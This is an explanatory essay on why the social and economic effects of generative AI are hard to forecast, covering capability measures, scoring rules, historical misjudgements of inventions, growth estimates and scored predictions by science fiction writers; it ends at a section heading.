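# Forecasting the social consequences of generative AI: why it is hard, and what speculative fiction and technical expertise contribute

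## What is being forecast, and how a forecast is judged

Generative AI refers to computer systems that produce text, images, sound, video or computer code in response to instructions, and that increasingly carry out whole tasks. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, describe these systems as using patterns in data, with an element of chance, to make something that fits its context. They list computer code, chemical structures and dance moves among the possible products. Older programs could write a formulaic report of a baseball game because their programmers had set the structure in advance. The language models behind ChatGPT, which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next, have no such fixed structure, and nobody has a full list of what they can write.

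OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CTV News reported that by the end of July 2026 the company counted more than one billion active users and two million businesses. Many generative AI systems now work as agents, which take a goal, use tools such as a web browser or a programming environment, and go through many steps without a person directing each one. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) looked at 19 software tasks that would take a human expert an estimated eight hours or more. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and stronger models have been released since.

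Economists call inventions with this sort of range general-purpose technologies. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out the idea in the early 1990s in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"*, with the steam engine and the electric motor as their historical cases. Many industries use such a technology, it has room to keep improving, and its improvement makes research more productive in the industries that use it. Baily and colleagues explain why the last trait matters by comparing the light bulb with the dynamo. The light bulb made workplaces safer and more productive, but once every workplace had one, the extra growth stopped. The dynamo replaced the belts that carried power from a factory's central engine to its machines. That saved energy and also let owners rearrange the factory, which brought further gains.

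Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI meets all three tests. *AI and the Economy* (2026) concludes the same about AI as a whole, and adds that the indirect effects may be much larger than the immediate gains in productivity. Indirect effects are hard to forecast because they depend on things that other people have yet to invent. Baily and colleagues give the example of the joint-stock company, which followed the three-masted sailing ship because large trading firms needed a way to finance long voyages. A shipwright had no particular reason to foresee this new form of company.

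### Capability, adoption and social effect

The prediction that AI will put junior lawyers out of work combines claims about capability (whether AI can draft a sound contract), adoption (what share of law firms hand over their drafting to it), and social effect (how many junior lawyers the firms hire and what work those lawyers do). These claims need different evidence, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

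Capability is the easiest of them to measure. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the best-known measure from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software tasks and records how long they take. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and the researchers fit a curve that relates an agent's chance of success to the time a human needed. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent with an eight-hour horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert eight hours, however long the agent itself takes.

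That is not the same as doing a lawyer's day of work, and METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. First, METR compares AI with people new to the work, such as new hires or freelancers, who lack an established employee's background. Second, the tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and horizons differ greatly between fields. Third, the tasks have clear instructions and results that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs involve other people and work that cannot be marked automatically, such as a contract that could satisfy a checklist and still be wrong for the client.

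Later evidence supports this, at least for AI research. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the commentator Ramez Naam (2026), compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact size of these ratios deserves little weight because they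 compare two different kinds of measurement, but the extrapolated horizons are longer, as METR's own caveats would lead one to expect.

Measuring adoption requires deciding what counts as use. A law firm may "use" AI because every partner drafts with it, or because one trainee tried it once. OpenAI's user numbers have a similar problem. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, a report from a small trade site, notes that the company's latest figure of 1.2 billion weekly users can include the same person more than once, since people have several accounts and devices. Timing is also hard to forecast. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but did so seven months late, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). The company was right about the direction and scale of growth but wrong about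 the date.

Social effect is the hardest part to forecast, and usually the part people care about. Suppose most firms adopt the drafting system. They might hire fewer juniors, or hire as many and have them check drafts. Cheaper contracts might bring in clients who previously went without a lawyer, so the firms could need more staff. Or partners might discover some years later that no juniors have learned to draft, and start hiring again. All of these outcomes are consistent with the same capability and rate of adoption. Baily and colleagues cite a 2025 McKinsey survey in which 80% of the firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings, so even the effects on a company's own earnings can lag well behind its use of the technology.

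### What each kind of statement claims

A forecast is a statement about the future precise enough for someone to mark it right or wrong, ideally with a probability attached. An example is "There is a 25% chance that the hundred largest law firms in the United States will hire at least a quarter fewer junior lawyers in 2032 than in 2026." If hiring falls by that much, the result counts somewhat against the forecast but does little to refute it, because an event with a 25% chance should happen one time in four.

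A conditional forecast gives the probability of an outcome if a stated condition is met. For example, it might put the chance of that fall in hiring at 40% if most large firms use AI for routine drafting by 2029. If they don't, the forecast is void and cannot be scored. Conditional forecasts are useful because they separate the links in the chain from a technology to its social consequences. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the drafting system works well enough, a 60% chance that most firms adopt it if it does, and a 40% chance that hiring falls if they adopt it. Multiplying the three gives about 22%. Hiring could also fall for other reasons, such as a recession. If there is a 10% chance of that when most firms do not adopt the system, and a 46% chance that they do not, this adds nearly 5 points and brings the overall forecast to about 26%. Even someone certain that the technology will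 work needs estimates for the other links to forecast hiring.

A scenario is a connected account of how a future might unfold. In one example, a drafting system appears, insurers approve it, firms stop recruiting and the law schools shrink. The author claims only that the sequence is coherent, so a step that does not follow, or a person who acts without a motive, counts against it more than the events failing to occur. Some scenarios can also be tested like forecasts, so readers who take a scenario for a prediction are not always being careless. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that narrates the approach of superhuman AI, contains dates and quantities, and Naam tests it against company data as one would test a forecast.

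Speculative fiction makes no claim about the actual future. A novel about the last human barrister is not proved false if barristers continue to exist. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Shahar Avin (2024), a researcher on global risk, notes that writers answer to audiences and critics, who do not judge a work mainly by its guidance about the future. Avin calls this limited accountability and adds other pressures on fiction, including the need to entertain and the need to give AI a body, since a robot is easier to film than an algorithm. Counting a novelist's "correct predictions" therefore measures something the novelist may never have attempted. Avin still values fiction for broadening how people think about the future and for raising hard ethical questions.

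### Who makes these statements

AI researchers and company leaders know the systems best, including ones the public has not seen, and their knowledge is strongest on capability. Company leaders also have products to sell, which is a reason to ask for their evidence but not to assume they are wrong. Economists study prices, wages and how firms take up new methods, so their expertise covers adoption and part of the social effect. Sociologists, political scientists and education researchers know how the affected institutions, such as schools and professions, work and what their members will resist. Historians know how long earlier technologies took to spread and what people at the time expected of them.

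Two further groups specialise in the future itself. Professional futurists build scenarios and run workshops, usually to help an organisation prepare for several outcomes. Generalist forecasters put probabilities on questions from any field, and the most successful are known as superforecasters. The name comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research programme led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by an American intelligence research agency between 2011 and 2015. Thousands of volunteers gave probabilities on questions about world affairs, most of which had answers within a year or so, and roughly the top 2% were called superforecasters. Their skill lies in finding relevant evidence, weighing it and revising their probabilities, and they may have no special knowledge of AI.

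Fiction writers know how to imagine a person living in a changed world. This is a kind of knowledge about social effects, though it doesn't include probabilities.

Avin thinks experts who write from within one discipline tend to argue well but predict poorly, partly because each sees only part of the subject and partly because they have little opportunity to calibrate. The tournaments can test whether any group predicts better than the others, but this requires a way to score predictions.

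### Keeping score

A forecaster normally begins with a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Suppose that in a typical year 30% of large law firms hire fewer junior lawyers than the year before. Then 30% is a sensible first guess for any one of these firms, and the forecaster adjusts it if there is specific evidence about that firm.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, take the stated probability *p*, subtract the outcome *o* (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), and square the result: (*p* − *o*)². A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns exactly 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the squared gaps for "yes" and "no", which doubles these figures,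 so scores from different studies are not always comparable.)

The error is squared so that forecasters expect a worse score if they overstate or understate their confidence. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *b* but announces *p*, the expected score is *b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*², which is smallest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *b*.

Suppose three people forecast whether each of twenty law firms will cut its junior hiring next year, and six of the firms later do so.

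| Forecaster | Stated probabilities | Sum of squared gaps | Brier score (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 30% for every firm | 6 × 0.49 + 14 × 0.09 = 4.20 | 0.21 |
| Omar | 90% for every firm | 6 × 0.01 + 14 × 0.81 = 11.40 | 0.57 |
| Ingrid | 50% for ten firms, of which five cut; 10% for the other ten, of which one cuts | 10 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.81 + 9 × 0.01 = 3.40 | 0.17 |

Omar has read about the new drafting system and is sure that it changes everything. He scores far worse than a person who says 50% each time. Ruth gives every firm the base rate of 30%. Since 30% of the firms made cuts, she is perfectly calibrated, meaning that her stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Ingrid is also perfectly calibrated, since cuts were made by half of the firms she put at 50% and a tenth of those she put at 10%. She scores better than Ruth because she also knew something about which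 firms were more likely to make cuts. Calibration alone is therefore a modest achievement, and twenty firms in one year is a small sample for judging it.

Surveys of expert opinion cannot replace this kind of record. As Avin points out, they show what experts believe but not why, and the estimates could all share the same flaw.

A claim that something "could happen" cannot be scored. Someone who says that AI could wipe out entry-level legal work is right whether or not it does. "Could" fits a probability of 1% as well as one of 90%, so there is no *p* to put into the formula, and without a date there is no set time to score the claim. Such a statement may still do some good by drawing attention to a danger that people have ignored. But to earn credit for foresight, its author must say what would be counted, by whom, by when and with what probability.

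Even then, the scoring can go wrong. In January 2026 Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any AI system would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance to a result between about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and about 40 (her 80th). By early March she thought the forecast much too low and guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours. A result that high would not by itself show poor calibration, since she had left a 20% chance of something above 40. A more basic problem is that by May METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, and nearly all of Cotra's range was above that. The update by Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, so a year-end figure may come from a different test from the one she had in mind.

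## Theoretical reasons why the social effects are hard to foresee

Cotra had trouble measuring capability, and testing models on longer tasks partly solves this. But better tests can't remove the difficulties of forecasting adoption and social effects. Sociologists, historians and economists wrote about these difficulties long before language models existed, and some of their arguments have held up better than others.

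### Abilities that appear unexpectedly

Even a language model's abilities can be hard to foresee. Its training loss, which measures how far off its predictions of text are, falls smoothly as developers add data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so a company can estimate the loss of a large model from a few small ones before paying for it. But customers want a model that can do particular tasks, such as adding up an invoice, and these abilities don't always improve as smoothly. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, a 2022 paper by Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives the addition of three-digit numbers by OpenAI's GPT-3 models as one example. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, a version with 13 billion got 8%, and the largest, with 175 billion, got 80%.

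A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that much of the jump came from how answers were scored. A sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Suppose a task has ten steps, and successive models get each step right 60%, 80% and 95% of the time. Their chances of getting all ten right are 0.6%, 11% and 60%, which looks like a leap even though the skill at each step grew steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic curves became smooth.

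This answers the original puzzle well, and it means that a forecaster who tracks the steps may see a jump coming. It helps less with social effects, because a model can become useful quite suddenly even if its skill improves gradually. An accountant, for example, can't use an invoice with nine correct digits out of ten. A forecaster can also only track tasks that somebody has thought of.

### Uses that depend on later inventions

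*Uncertainty and Technological Change*, a 1996 conference paper by the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg, uses the laser to show how people can misjudge an invention that plainly works. Patent lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company AT&T, at first refused to patent the laser because light waves had never mattered to communications, so they saw little bearing on the telephone business. A laser is of no particular use for telephone calls without optical fibre, and the fibre available in the early 1960s was too primitive. The best transatlantic cable of 1966 carried 138 conversations at once, while the first fibre-optic one, which went into service in 1988, could carry 40,000. As late as 1981, a book on the telecommunications industry that Rosenberg considers excellent did not discuss fibre optics.

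Predicting the effects of one invention may require predicting another, as Bresnahan points out for general-purpose technologies. The knowledge needed is also spread across specialists. A physicist knows lasers and a surgeon knows what goes wrong in eye operations, but neither can easily work out alone that lasers will be useful in eye surgery.

Rosenberg's cases include several kinds of mistake. In 1949 Thomas Watson senior, the president of IBM, rejected the idea of a large market for computers. The first electronic digital computer had 18,000 vacuum tubes and filled a room more than 100 feet long, and Rosenberg suggests that Watson may have been roughly right about the market for a machine like that. But Watson did not foresee how much smaller, cheaper and more reliable computers would become. Howard Aiken, who had helped to invent the computer, underestimated its range of uses. In 1956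 he still thought it would be an amazing coincidence if one basic design suited both differential equations and a department store's bills. Others saw a new technology as an accessory to an old one. Alexander Graham Bell titled his telephone patent as an improvement in telegraphy, and Western Union, the telegraph company, turned down the chance to buy it for $100,000.

Rosenberg concludes that social effects cannot be deduced from a piece of hardware, and that imagination is often scarcer than technical expertise. He compares Guglielmo Marconi, who understood radio and expected ships and navies to use it for private messages, with David Sarnoff, an uneducated immigrant who pictured music and news in every home. The example is weaker than it looks, because Sarnoff went on to lead RCA, a company that could build what he had pictured, so he did not simply predict broadcasting. Joel Mokyr, another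 economic historian, replied at the same conference that science fiction writers had never lacked imagination, but that the worlds they imagined had little in common with the one that arrived.

Luc Soete, an economist who also replied, objected more generally that historians are interested in technologies whose effects surprised people, so a collection of famous cases will be full of surprises. Rosenberg chose his cases for their economic importance and admitted that they were anecdotes. They show that well-placed experts can miss enormous uses, but not how often this happens. Estimating that would require a list of major technologies drawn up without regard to how the predictions turned out.

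Soete also doubted that all technologies are equally unpredictable. Chip designers follow a fairly steady engineering path, whereas drug research proceeds by trial and error. The capability of language models seems to improve steadily, as with chips, while their uses are found by trial and error, as with drugs. Doctors first prescribed beta-blockers for two heart conditions, but by the time Rosenberg wrote, they were prescribing the same drugs, chemically unchanged, for more than twenty conditions, including alcoholism.

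### Delays while firms reorganise

Even after someone finds a use for a technology, firms have to reorganize around it, and they may have good reasons to wait. American factories were slow to adopt electric power after the first dynamos of the early 1880s. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, quotes the economic historian Paul David, who says the main cause was that it was unprofitable to replace plants that still worked. Many owners who did buy a dynamo attached it to the old system of shafts, and so missed most of the gains from a new layout. According to Rosenberg, a quarter of American factories used electric power in 1910, and three quarters did by 1930. The early adopters were mostly new industries with no old plants to replace. Electrification took about forty years to raise productivity markedly.

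Measurement adds to the delay. Suppose a firm of 100 people makes 100 units a year, then sets ten of them to redesign its work around AI, and output drops to 90. Measured productivity falls 10% because statisticians count the ten people's hours but not the know-how those hours produce. If output later reaches 120, the statistics exaggerate the improvement, since part of it is a return on the uncounted know-how. Economists call this dip and rise the productivity J-curve.

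Some evidence fits the idea. *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, a working paper from August 2026, links firms' investment in AI to productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade, and attributes the gains to know-how that firms build up by doing the work. *Firms Investing More in AI Experienced Roughly One Additional Percentage Point* (Long, 2026) summarises research by Tania Babina and colleagues, which found that productivity grew about one percentage point a year faster between 2018 and 2024 at firms that raised their AI investment. However, well-run firms may invest early and also grow quickly for reasons unrelated to AI. The pattern is harder to see in figures for the whole American economy. Ma (2026), writing in Fortune in February, described economists arguing over whether the J-curve's upturn had begun.

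Past delays are much less useful for predicting when the benefits will arrive. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) count thirty years from the machine learning of the 1990s, by analogy with electricity, and expect an effect on productivity within the next few years. A forecaster who starts with ChatGPT in 2022 and uses Rosenberg's forty years gets 2062. The history of the dynamo does not show which starting point is right. Soete was already suspicious of such analogies in 1996, when people were using electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. He noted that the price of information processing was falling faster than the price of electricity had, so computers should have spread faster too. The theory also treats disappointing figures as a sign of gains to come, so no figures can count against it unless its supporters name a date.

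Amara's law is a good adage but not a tested finding. In 1978 Roy Amara, then president of the Institute for the Future, a forecasting organisation, remarked that people tend to overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Electricity and computers both seem to fit. To test the law, someone would have to define when the short run ends and collect forecasts about technologies that flopped as well as those that spread. The supersonic airliner Concorde flew well but, by Rosenberg's account, cost British and French taxpayers several billion dollars. People who expected supersonic travel to become ordinary overestimated its effect both in the short run and over the following half-century.

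### Collingridge's dilemma

If effects arrive late, a government that waits to see them may find the technology hard to change. David Collingridge, of the University of Aston in England, explained why in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, society can change its course cheaply but knows too little about the harm to justify doing so. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and users have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

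*AI Law Competition and Collingridge Dilemma's Policy Dimension* (Shen, 2026) argues that AI worsens the Collingridge dilemma because it changes quickly, is opaque, and spreads across many sectors in which one failure can set off others. ChatGPT reached a billion users in less than four years, and at that speed people can become dependent on a system before anyone has finished studying its effects. Rapid spread therefore makes the technology harder to change, although it also makes the effects visible sooner.

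In *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, a 2018 review of Collingridge's work, Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his thinking. Collingridge argued for decisions whose mistakes people could discover quickly and correct cheaply, rather than for better forecasts. He listed four features that make this difficult, all of which nuclear power has: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

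Generative AI is a mixed case by this test. A company can change a model on its own servers for every user at once, which makes some mistakes easy to correct, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Data centres are as capital-intensive as anything on Collingridge's list. The habits that form around the software may be the slowest to reverse. A law firm that stopped training juniors, for example, could cancel its AI subscription immediately and still need years to replace the missing lawyers.

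Collingridge also thought more foresight was possible than the dilemma alone suggests. In his view, knowledge of similar past decisions could help people avoid big mistakes even when they knew little about the technology itself.

### People's motives, and their reactions to forecasts

The partners of that law firm might know that they will need experienced lawyers in ten years. The American sociologist Robert Merton dealt with this kind of case in a 1936 article, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Some consequences surprise people because they lack the relevant knowledge, or because getting it would take more effort than seems worthwhile. Others follow from error, and Merton's main example was the assumption that whatever worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so much that they do not consider what else will follow, which he called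 the "imperious immediacy of interest". Or they may act on a basic value and consider the consequences irrelevant.

Better forecasts would help with ignorance and some errors, but they would have little effect on partners who care mainly about this year's profits. Some unanticipated consequences could therefore have been anticipated, which somewhat weakens the argument from ignorance. When a social effect of AI surprises people, it is worth checking whether somebody had warned of it and been ignored.

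Merton's final point was that a prediction can change what it predicts. Karl Marx forecast that wealth would become ever more concentrated and workers ever poorer. Socialists spread this prediction, workers organised, and collective bargaining slowed the process. Merton later called the opposite case, in which a false belief makes itself true, a "self-fulfilling prophecy". For example, a sound bank fails if its depositors all withdraw their money because they believe it is about to fail.

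Both are reflexive forecasts, which alter the outcome because people act on them. Collingridge described one in energy planning that he called the hedging circle. Planners who fear a shortage more than a surplus assume high growth in demand and build power stations to match. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand grows as forecast, although other futures were possible. In Genus and Stirling's account, the planners see more centralised supply as the safer choice and alternatives such as energy efficiency as riskier than they are.

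A published forecast can change the outcome it predicts. Let *p* be the published probability that large law firms will cut junior hiring next year, and suppose that firms copy what they expect others to do, so that the actual probability becomes 0.2 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 20% then makes the actual probability 30%, and a forecast of 90% makes it 65%, but a forecast of 40% is correct. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that such a self-consistent forecast exists under fairly general conditions. Reflexivity therefore leaves accurate forecasting possible in principle, but the forecaster has to know how strongly people will react (the 0.5 in this example) and usually has no way to measure it beforehand.

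Reflexivity also makes accuracy scores a poor measure of how useful a forecast was. Suppose a researcher announces an 80% chance of a wave of AI-assisted bank fraud, banks tighten their checks in response, and no wave comes. The forecast gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%, even though the warning may have prevented the fraud.

### How the errors multiply

The uncertainties about capability, adoption and effect also combine. Suppose a forecaster's best guesses are that AI could do 40% of junior lawyers' work, that firms will hand over half of that, and that they will hire one hour less of labour for every four hours saved. Together, these guesses imply a 5% fall in hiring (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.05).

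Now suppose that each guess is good to within a factor of 2, in the sense that nine times in ten the truth lies between half the guess and double it. If all three were too low by a factor of 2, the answer would be too low by a factor of 8, but independent errors seldom line up like that. To see how they combine, assume that they are lognormal, so that the logarithm of each error follows a bell curve. (This is only an approximation, since a share of work cannot exceed 100%.) When quantities multiply, their logarithms add. The variances of independent errors add as well, so the spread grows with the square root of the number of factors. Three errors of log 2 combine into one of √3 × log 2, and the product is good to within

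2^√3 ≈ 3.3

in either direction. The forecast of a 5% fall becomes a range from 1.5% to about 17%, or elevenfold from bottom to top.

If an engineer could tell the forecaster exactly what the system can do, the error would shrink to a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7, in either direction. The forecast would still span a sevenfold range, from 1.9% to 13%.

Treating the three errors as independent probably makes the range too narrow, because a person who overrates AI's abilities will probably overrate the speed of adoption too. If the errors always moved together, the product would be uncertain by a factor of 8 either way, and the range would run from 0.6% to 40%. The calculation also assumes that hiring will fall, when it might rise. Rosenberg would object even to the factor of 2, because he thought that people have no informative probability distribution at all for many new technologies, and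 that "ignorance" is a better word for this than "uncertainty".

### Two estimates of AI and growth

Economists have used this kind of multiplication to make real estimates. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (circulated in 2024, published in a journal in 2025), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimates how much AI will add to total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. He uses Hulten's theorem, which implies that if AI works by making particular tasks cheaper, the economy-wide gain is the share of GDP in those tasks times their average cost saving. Aghion and Bunel split both the share and the saving into two factors and use their own numbers.

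| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 0.199 | 0.60 | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks in which AI is worth using | 0.23 | 0.50 | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 0.27 | 0.40 | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of value in exposed tasks | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.0 |
| Gain over ten years | 0.7% | 6.8% | 9.7 |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 9.7 |

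Acemoglu's published version gives an upper limit of 0.66% over the decade, which still rounds to 0.07 percentage points a year. The two estimates use the same formula and differ almost tenfold, although no single factor in the formula differs by much more than threefold.

Exposure is the largest source of the tenfold disagreement about economic growth. It accounts for nearly half of the gap on a logarithmic scale, where the contributions add up. The exposure estimates differ because the studies define "exposed" differently. The 0.199 comes from a study of whether language models could greatly shorten the time a task takes. The 0.60 comes from a study of the human abilities a job requires, and it is a share of tasks, which Aghion and Bunel assume to be close to the share of GDP. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) counts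 a job as exposed if generative AI could automate at least half of its activities.

The second factor involves a real disagreement about the future. Both versions start from a study of computer vision, which found that using AI made financial sense for 23% of the suitable tasks at current costs. Acemoglu keeps that figure for the decade. Aghion and Bunel assume that computing costs fall by 22% a year, which raises it to about 50%, and a fall of 50% a year would raise it to 80%. Their approach is more convincing, because keeping the share fixed means assuming that AI gets no cheaper to use in ten years. But neither side has much reason to expect the computer vision figures to apply to systems that write.

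The estimated savings depend on which experiments one averages. Acemoglu's 27% is the mean of a 40% gain for professionals doing writing tasks and a 14% gain for customer service staff in their first month with an AI assistant. Aghion and Bunel get a mean of 40% by using the gain of about 25% that customer service staff reached later and adding a 56% gain from a study of programmers, which Acemoglu had left out because the task was too narrow. All three studies date from 2023 and tested systems far weaker than those of 2026, so even the higher figure may now be too low. But Acemoglu warns that early experiments used tasks that are easy for AI to learn, and that savings may be smaller elsewhere. This is a particular problem for the higher estimate, because a wider definition of exposure includes more work that is nothing like customer service or short pieces of writing, which makes it less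 safe to apply a 40% saving to all of it.

Aghion and Bunel get a range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year by setting all the factors low or all of them high. The top of the range is nearly nineteen times the bottom before rounding, but if the errors were independent, it would be closer to six times. They also make estimates without the factors, by comparing AI with past technologies. Productivity growth rises by 0.8 points a year if AI matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, and by 1.3 if it matches electricity in Europe in the 1920s. This method avoids multiplying uncertain factors but assumes that AI's effect will be comparable to that of major past technologies. The economist Jonathan Haskel and a co-author work instead from investment in software, data and other intangible assets. In a talk abstract posted by MS2Discovery, a research institute at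 a Canadian university, their central estimate is that AI will raise labour productivity growth by up to 1 point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe. The same technology is on sale in both places, so the difference has to come from how firms in each place invest.

Estimates of AI's economic impact may still miss the largest effect. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole macroeconomic impact but sets aside the most important channels. Aghion and Bunel acknowledge that they also leave out one of these channels, which is that AI might speed up research itself. Making tasks cheaper raises growth only until every firm has adopted the technology, whereas a faster flow of new ideas could raise it permanently. Aghion and Bunel also note that growth could be held back because a few large companies control the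 data and computing power that newcomers would need. They don't estimate the size of either effect.

### What can be foreseen anyway

Rosenberg recounts in a footnote a story about a sceptical member of parliament who asked Michael Faraday what his discovery of electromagnetic induction was good for. Faraday supposedly answered that he did not know, but was quite certain that the government would one day tax it. He could make this excellent forecast without knowing which electrical appliances would be invented, because he understood that governments tax whatever is valuable.

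Some effects of generative AI follow from incentives in the same way. If a machine makes persuasive text nearly free, people who profit from sending it in bulk will send more. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early predecessor of the models in ChatGPT, partly because it feared that people would use it to produce spam, phishing messages and misleading news. OpenAI could not have predicted the particular frauds or their victims, but it correctly predicted the general kinds of misuse. Students' incentive to hand in essays they had not written was just as easy to see.

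Mokyr calls the middle ground "bounded contingency". Biologists cannot predict which species will evolve, but they can say that a 300-pound insect would not survive. Mokyr does not count this as prediction, which seems too strict, since planners often need to know what can be ruled out. He also points out, as Rosenberg does not, that people who expect to lose from an invention tend to resist it, sometimes violently. Angry neighbours drove out John Kay, who invented the flying shuttle for weaving, and Barthélemy Thimonnier, a French inventor of the sewing machine. A forecaster in 2022 could have been fairly sure that illustrators and actors would fight generative AI, though not that they would win any particular concession.

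Forecasters cannot always predict even the direction of an effect. The growth estimates are weak evidence of direction because they multiply positive factors together, so they could only come out positive. When incentives pull in opposite directions, the net effect depends on their relative sizes, which the chained calculation leaves very uncertain. A forecaster can safely say that cheaper drafting will lead to more legal documents, but whether it leads to fewer junior lawyers depends on how many new clients the lower prices attract, which the forecaster has to estimate.

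## Past predictions by futurists, science fiction writers and engineers, scored

To avoid Soete's objection to famous cases, researchers can choose forecasters before looking at how they did, gather as many of their predictions as possible and score every one. Several people have tried something like this, and they report hit rates for professional futurists ranging from 3% to 86%, though the 86% is one futurist's score for his own predictions.

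### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century for humanity. Sceptics, including the economist Tyler Cowen, asked how well past thinkers had predicted the future, including those who had not become famous for being right. *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022) describes how Karnofsky asked Arb Research, a small consultancy, to score the predictions of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, the "Big Three" of mid-twentieth-century science fiction. He picked them by searching for that phrase, reasoning that they owed their fame to entertaining stories rather than accurate predictions.

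Arb scored only nonfiction, so Asimov's robot novels did not affect his score. Its researchers collected 475 files of books, essays and interviews, about a third of the three writers' nonfiction. In about eight weeks, they and their contractors extracted hundreds of predictions and marked each one right, wrong or ambiguous, counting near misses as ambiguous. The line between fiction and nonfiction is slightly blurred, because Clarke's *July 20, 2019*, a 1986 book of speculation, includes imagined people. For example, Arb marked wrong the book's prediction that one of them, Halley Archer, began "antideath hormone therapy" in 2002, at the age of 92.

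Most of the predictions had no target date. Arb usually gave these the average time horizon of the same author's dated predictions, so an undated prediction Clarke made in 1960 was treated as due in 1997. The scorers also rated difficulty from 1 to 5. A prediction rated 1 was already common knowledge when the author made it, a 2 was the expert consensus, and a 3 was speculative but in line with a trend. A 4 was ahead of the trend or unusually detailed, and a 5 had no basis in any trend.

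The table gives the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, excluding ambiguous ones. The column on the economy and culture is the total minus the technology predictions.

| Writer | All predictions | What technology could do | Technology's effect on the economy or culture | Difficult predictions (4 or 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
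| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Karnofsky's figures give 32% for Heinlein, though he writes that it is closer to 35%. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech of Arb judged that the three writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

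Some of the accurate predictions are impressive. In 1964 Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, with a manned expedition in preparation, and that people would use the screen of a phone to study documents and read passages from books. But he also expected cars to travel a foot or two above the ground, and a 2014 World's Fair, which never took place, to show life-size ballet inside a revolving transparent cube. Clarke said in 1964 that satellites would let people reach their friends without knowing where those friends were, and do business from Bali as easily as from London. But in 1949 he had expected robot explorers "dotted all over Mars" by about 1983.

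Heinlein's correct predictions are less impressive. One was that nobody would travel in time. He also predicted that people would probably still be looking for a cure for the common cold and, elsewhere, that they would have conquered it, so one of the two had to be right.

Asimov did not claim to be able to predict the future. The Big Issue recounts that his story "Everest", which predicted that no one would ever climb the mountain, came out seven months after Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit.

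### How much depends on the scorer

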